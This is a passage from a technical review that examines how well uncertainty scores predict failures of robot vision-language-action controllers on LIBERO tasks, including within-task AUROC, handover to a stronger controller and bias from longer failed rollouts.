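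Each correlation is calculated from only ten tasks. If these were a random sample of tasks, a correlation of 0.71 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over training rounds and repeated runs reduces the noise from training but does not add tasks. The results are therefore better evidence about these tasks than about new ones.

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment with the original code. They scored the controller before it received new demonstrations and again after ten rounds of randomly chosen ones. VFD's average correlation was 0.75, close to the original 0.71, and the other scores ranked in nearly the same order as before. Kernel variance, which needs only one trained controller, reached 0.77 when computed from the vision-language model and 0.75 when computed from the action head.

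They then added a reference that does not estimate uncertainty at all. For a task with $n_k$ training demonstrations, it is simply

$$u_k = \frac{1}{1+n_k}$$

This count reached 0.82, at least as high as every uncertainty score. A robot cannot use it for a new task or an altered scene, but it shows how little information a score needs to do well in this test.

The training data explain the result. Before the new demonstrations, the controller had trained on three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed the other seven. A score therefore does well if it separates the familiar tasks from the unfamiliar ones. If no two tasks have the same success rate, a score that separates the two groups perfectly but orders the tasks within each group at random still has an average correlation of 0.64.

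Other results support this. Across nine scores, the more closely a score followed the demonstration count, the more strongly it correlated with success. This relation was almost perfectly linear before the new demonstrations and remained strong after ten rounds. Even ACE, which measures the spread of one controller's actions, had a correlation of 0.64 with the count at the start. That fell to 0.21 once every task had some demonstrations, while VFD's was still 0.82.

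Knowing which tasks the data cover helps in choosing what to demonstrate next. Keller and colleagues repeated SAVE, the procedure for requesting demonstrations, and final success was 61.9% with VFD, compared with 54.7% with random requests. They did not reproduce VFD's lead over GU, which reached 64.4%, and kernel variance on the vision-language model reached 65.7%. Each method had three training runs, too few to rank VFD, GU and kernel variance. When a robot is about to attempt a task it has practised, however, it is more useful to know whether that attempt will fail.

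### Predicting failure within a task

Keller and colleagues ran SmolVLA three times from each of 50 starting situations per task to separate the effect of the starting situation from luck. Before the new demonstrations, differences between tasks explained 71–76% of the variance in outcomes, and reproducible differences between starts of the same task explained only 3–7%. After ten rounds, differences between tasks explained 27–37%, and reproducible differences between starts explained 20–25%. The remaining 44% was variation between attempts from the same start.

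After ten rounds, the within-task AUROC for scores from the opening view averaged 0.61 for kernel variance on the action head, 0.57 for kernel variance on the vision-language model, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. The 95% interval for the highest average was 0.56 to 0.66. All four are only slightly better than guessing, even though the same scores ranked whole tasks well.

Luck limits how well any score can predict failure here. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts from half the starts and 20% from the other half. Even a perfect score, which would rank every hard start above every easy one, would have an AUROC of only 0.80, because some attempts from easy starts fail and some from hard starts succeed. In this example, the starts explain about a third of the variance within the task, similar to their share in SmolVLA's results after ten rounds. The scores still fell well short of such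 a limit.

The two kinds of score also ranked the starts differently by uncertainty. Within tasks, the rank correlation between VFD and kernel variance on the vision-language model was only 0.25–0.27, although it had been 0.81 over all starts before the new demonstrations. The outcomes were too noisy to show which ranking was right. LIBERO's ordinary starting situations differ little, so the test could have shown only a weak relation between uncertainty and failure anyway.

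### Handing over to a stronger controller

A more practical test is whether handing over the most uncertain starts improves results. Keller and colleagues trained a stronger controller on all the tasks and ran both controllers from the same starts. Let $A_u(q)$ be the overall success rate if the stronger controller takes over the fraction $q$ of starts with the highest score. Their measure compares the score with random selection and with the best selection in hindsight:

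$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big[A_u(q) - A_{\text{random}}(q)\big]\,dq}{\int_0^1 \big[A_{\text{best}}(q) - A_{\text{random}}(q)\big]\,dq}$$

The handover score is 0 for random selection and 1 for perfect selection. It differs from AUROC because predicting a failure doesn't raise the score if the stronger controller would fail too.

When they ranked starts from all tasks together, kernel variance on the action head scored 0.51 and VFD 0.48. The demonstration count scored 0.52, so knowing only the task was again enough to match them. To remove the advantage of knowing the task, they then handed over the same fraction of starts within every task. They did this with ordinary starts and, in a separate experiment, with starts altered by changes such as reworded instructions, dimmed lights and a blacked-out wrist camera.

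| Method of ranking starts within a task | Ordinary starts: failure AUROC | Ordinary starts: handover score | With altered starts: failure AUROC | With altered starts: handover score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, action head | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Kernel variance, vision-language model | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| VFD | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Stronger controller's advantage in one earlier attempt | – | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

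The last row shows the result of ranking the starts by the stronger controller's advantage in one attempt and testing that ranking on two others. This direct but noisy information was more useful than any uncertainty score with ordinary starts, but all three scores did considerably better than it when altered starts were included. So uncertainty can predict failure within a task if the situations differ enough in ways that affect the controller's performance.

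Much of the benefit came from a few alterations. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger controller succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original one in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the rates were 58% and 13%. The stronger controller had trained on these kinds of alteration, which prepared it well for the test. When an obstruction hid part of the target, its success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original controller's. Handing those starts to the stronger controller would have reduced success, even if the uncertainty score had identified them correctly.

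Alterations that VFD and the two kernel scores detected better also tended to reduce success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75–0.79 between detection and lost success. There were large exceptions. Among the alterations that kernel variance on the action head detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 points, while others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

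### Failed rollouts last longer

Keller and colleagues scored these starts before the robot moved. The tests of PFD and VFD as alarms instead used the highest score in a whole rollout, as did *SAFE*. This suits an alarm that can sound at any step, but it introduces a bias. A successful rollout usually ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed one often continues until the time limit and so has more chances to produce a high score.

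A score made of random numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a failed rollout has $n_f$ scores and a successful one has $n_s$, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The highest of them is equally likely to be any one, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n_f}{n_f+n_s}$$

If failures last twice as long as successes, a meaningless score has an AUROC of 0.67. Longer failures also inflate balanced accuracy. If each score has a 5% chance of exceeding the alarm level, an alarm sounds in 64% of rollouts with 20 scores and 40% of those with 10. If the longer rollouts are the failures, balanced accuracy is 0.62. Scores in real rollouts are not independent, so the actual effect may be larger or smaller.

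Rollout length affects scores that add up over time even more. If every step contributes the same positive amount, the longest rollouts have the highest totals, and AUROC is 1 whenever all failures outlast all successes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found such a case on LIBERO-Spatial, where the number of times the controller had made a new prediction identified the failures with an AUROC of 1.000.

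A high score can also come too late to predict a failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that failed rollouts of OpenVLA ran to the time limit, and that 64–66% of their frames came after the failure had begun. Those frames can help a detector recognise a failure but not predict it. All the detectors in that study had an AUROC of 1.00 on LIBERO-Spatial, where the length of the rollout was itself enough to tell failures from successes.

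One remedy is to cut all recordings to the same length. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) did this with faulty demonstrations in which the arm dropped a bowl and kept moving until step 500, while good demonstrations ended after about 325 steps. Total distance travelled identified the faulty demonstrations with an AUROC of 1.000. After every recording was cut to 324 steps, the AUROC fell to 0.500, or chance, because the measure had detected only the recordings' length. The bowl was already falling by then in 91% of the faulty demonstrations, so most of the shortened recordings still included the failure.

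Li, Tan and colleagues use a different remedy that keeps the later part of a rollout. At each moment, they compare a rollout that will fail only with others that are still running. If 40 rollouts are still running at the tenth prediction and ten of them will fail, they compare those ten with the other 30 and exclude rollouts that have already succeeded. Their score measures how much the predicted actions differ between rewordings of the same instruction. Its AUROC in this comparison was 0.598–0.620, and the other sources of disagreement they tested were at chance level. These values are close to the within-task results of Keller and colleagues, although the scores and controllers were different.

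This comparison can still include frames recorded after the failure. To test whether uncertainty warns of a failure, researchers also need to know when the failure happened. The early-detection measure of Podolinsky and colleagues counts an alarm only if it sounds no later than the failure. In 24.5% of 110 failed rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot got stuck, on average after 10.3 seconds. An alarm after the robot gets stuck doesn't count, however long it stays stuck. This rule can reverse the bias, because a failed rollout now has less time to trigger an alarm than a successful one. A random score could therefore do worse than chance, which makes a good result more convincing.

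Neither team reports the AUROC of rollout length alone, so how much length contributed to the PFD and VFD results is unclear. Length cannot explain everything, because all five scores in Lee and Har's study used the same rollouts, yet some had AUROCs below 0.5 and others above 0.9. The comparison between scores is therefore probably more reliable than their absolute AUROCs. It may still not be entirely fair, because a score that fluctuates from step to step gains more from a long rollout than a steady one does.

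### Why the results conflict

RND was the best score for the black cup, ranked fourth of five on LIBERO-PRO, and was prone to false alarms on the other real robot. These results differ partly because the studies set up RND differently. Lee and Har fitted it to successful rollouts, using features from the controller's final layer. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues fitted it to the training demonstrations, using features from the middle of the vision-language model. Human demonstrations may not contain the small, harmless deviations that a robot makes when it succeeds, so RND fitted to them could score ordinary successes as unfamiliar.

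The two real-robot tests also varied different things. Every test rollout in the first used the same black cup, so differences in novelty between rollouts probably reflected the robot's behaviour. The second added objects such as fruit and a pan to the background. These objects change the camera images even when the robot works normally, so they can easily affect a score based on the input. VFD was less sensitive to them because it responds only if they make the models predict different actions.

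ACE did well on LIBERO-PRO but caught only 22% of failures on the real arm in the VFD study. The arm's controller had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. It may have learned such a narrow set of movements that its samples agreed even when they were wrong, but the study does not report how often this happened.

The tests also differ in whether they mix tasks. Lee and Har computed each AUROC over ten tasks together. Suppose a robot fails 90% of attempts at five tasks and 10% at the other five. A score that is high for every attempt at the five hard tasks and low for every other attempt has an AUROC of 0.90, although it is the same for failures and successes at any one task. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues set a separate alarm level for each task, which removes much of this advantage. The AUROC of 0.866 for PFD and the within-task AUROC of 0.55 for VFD therefore do not show that PFD is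 the better score. The two results also differ in the controller, the alterations and whether the score uses a whole rollout or one opening view.

Results from simulation may also be too optimistic for real robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a detector that uses selected internal features reached an AUROC of only 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. The tests were small, with 8 successes in each and 11 and 14 failures respectively. But when the researchers repeatedly drew equally small sets from their simulated rollouts, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.
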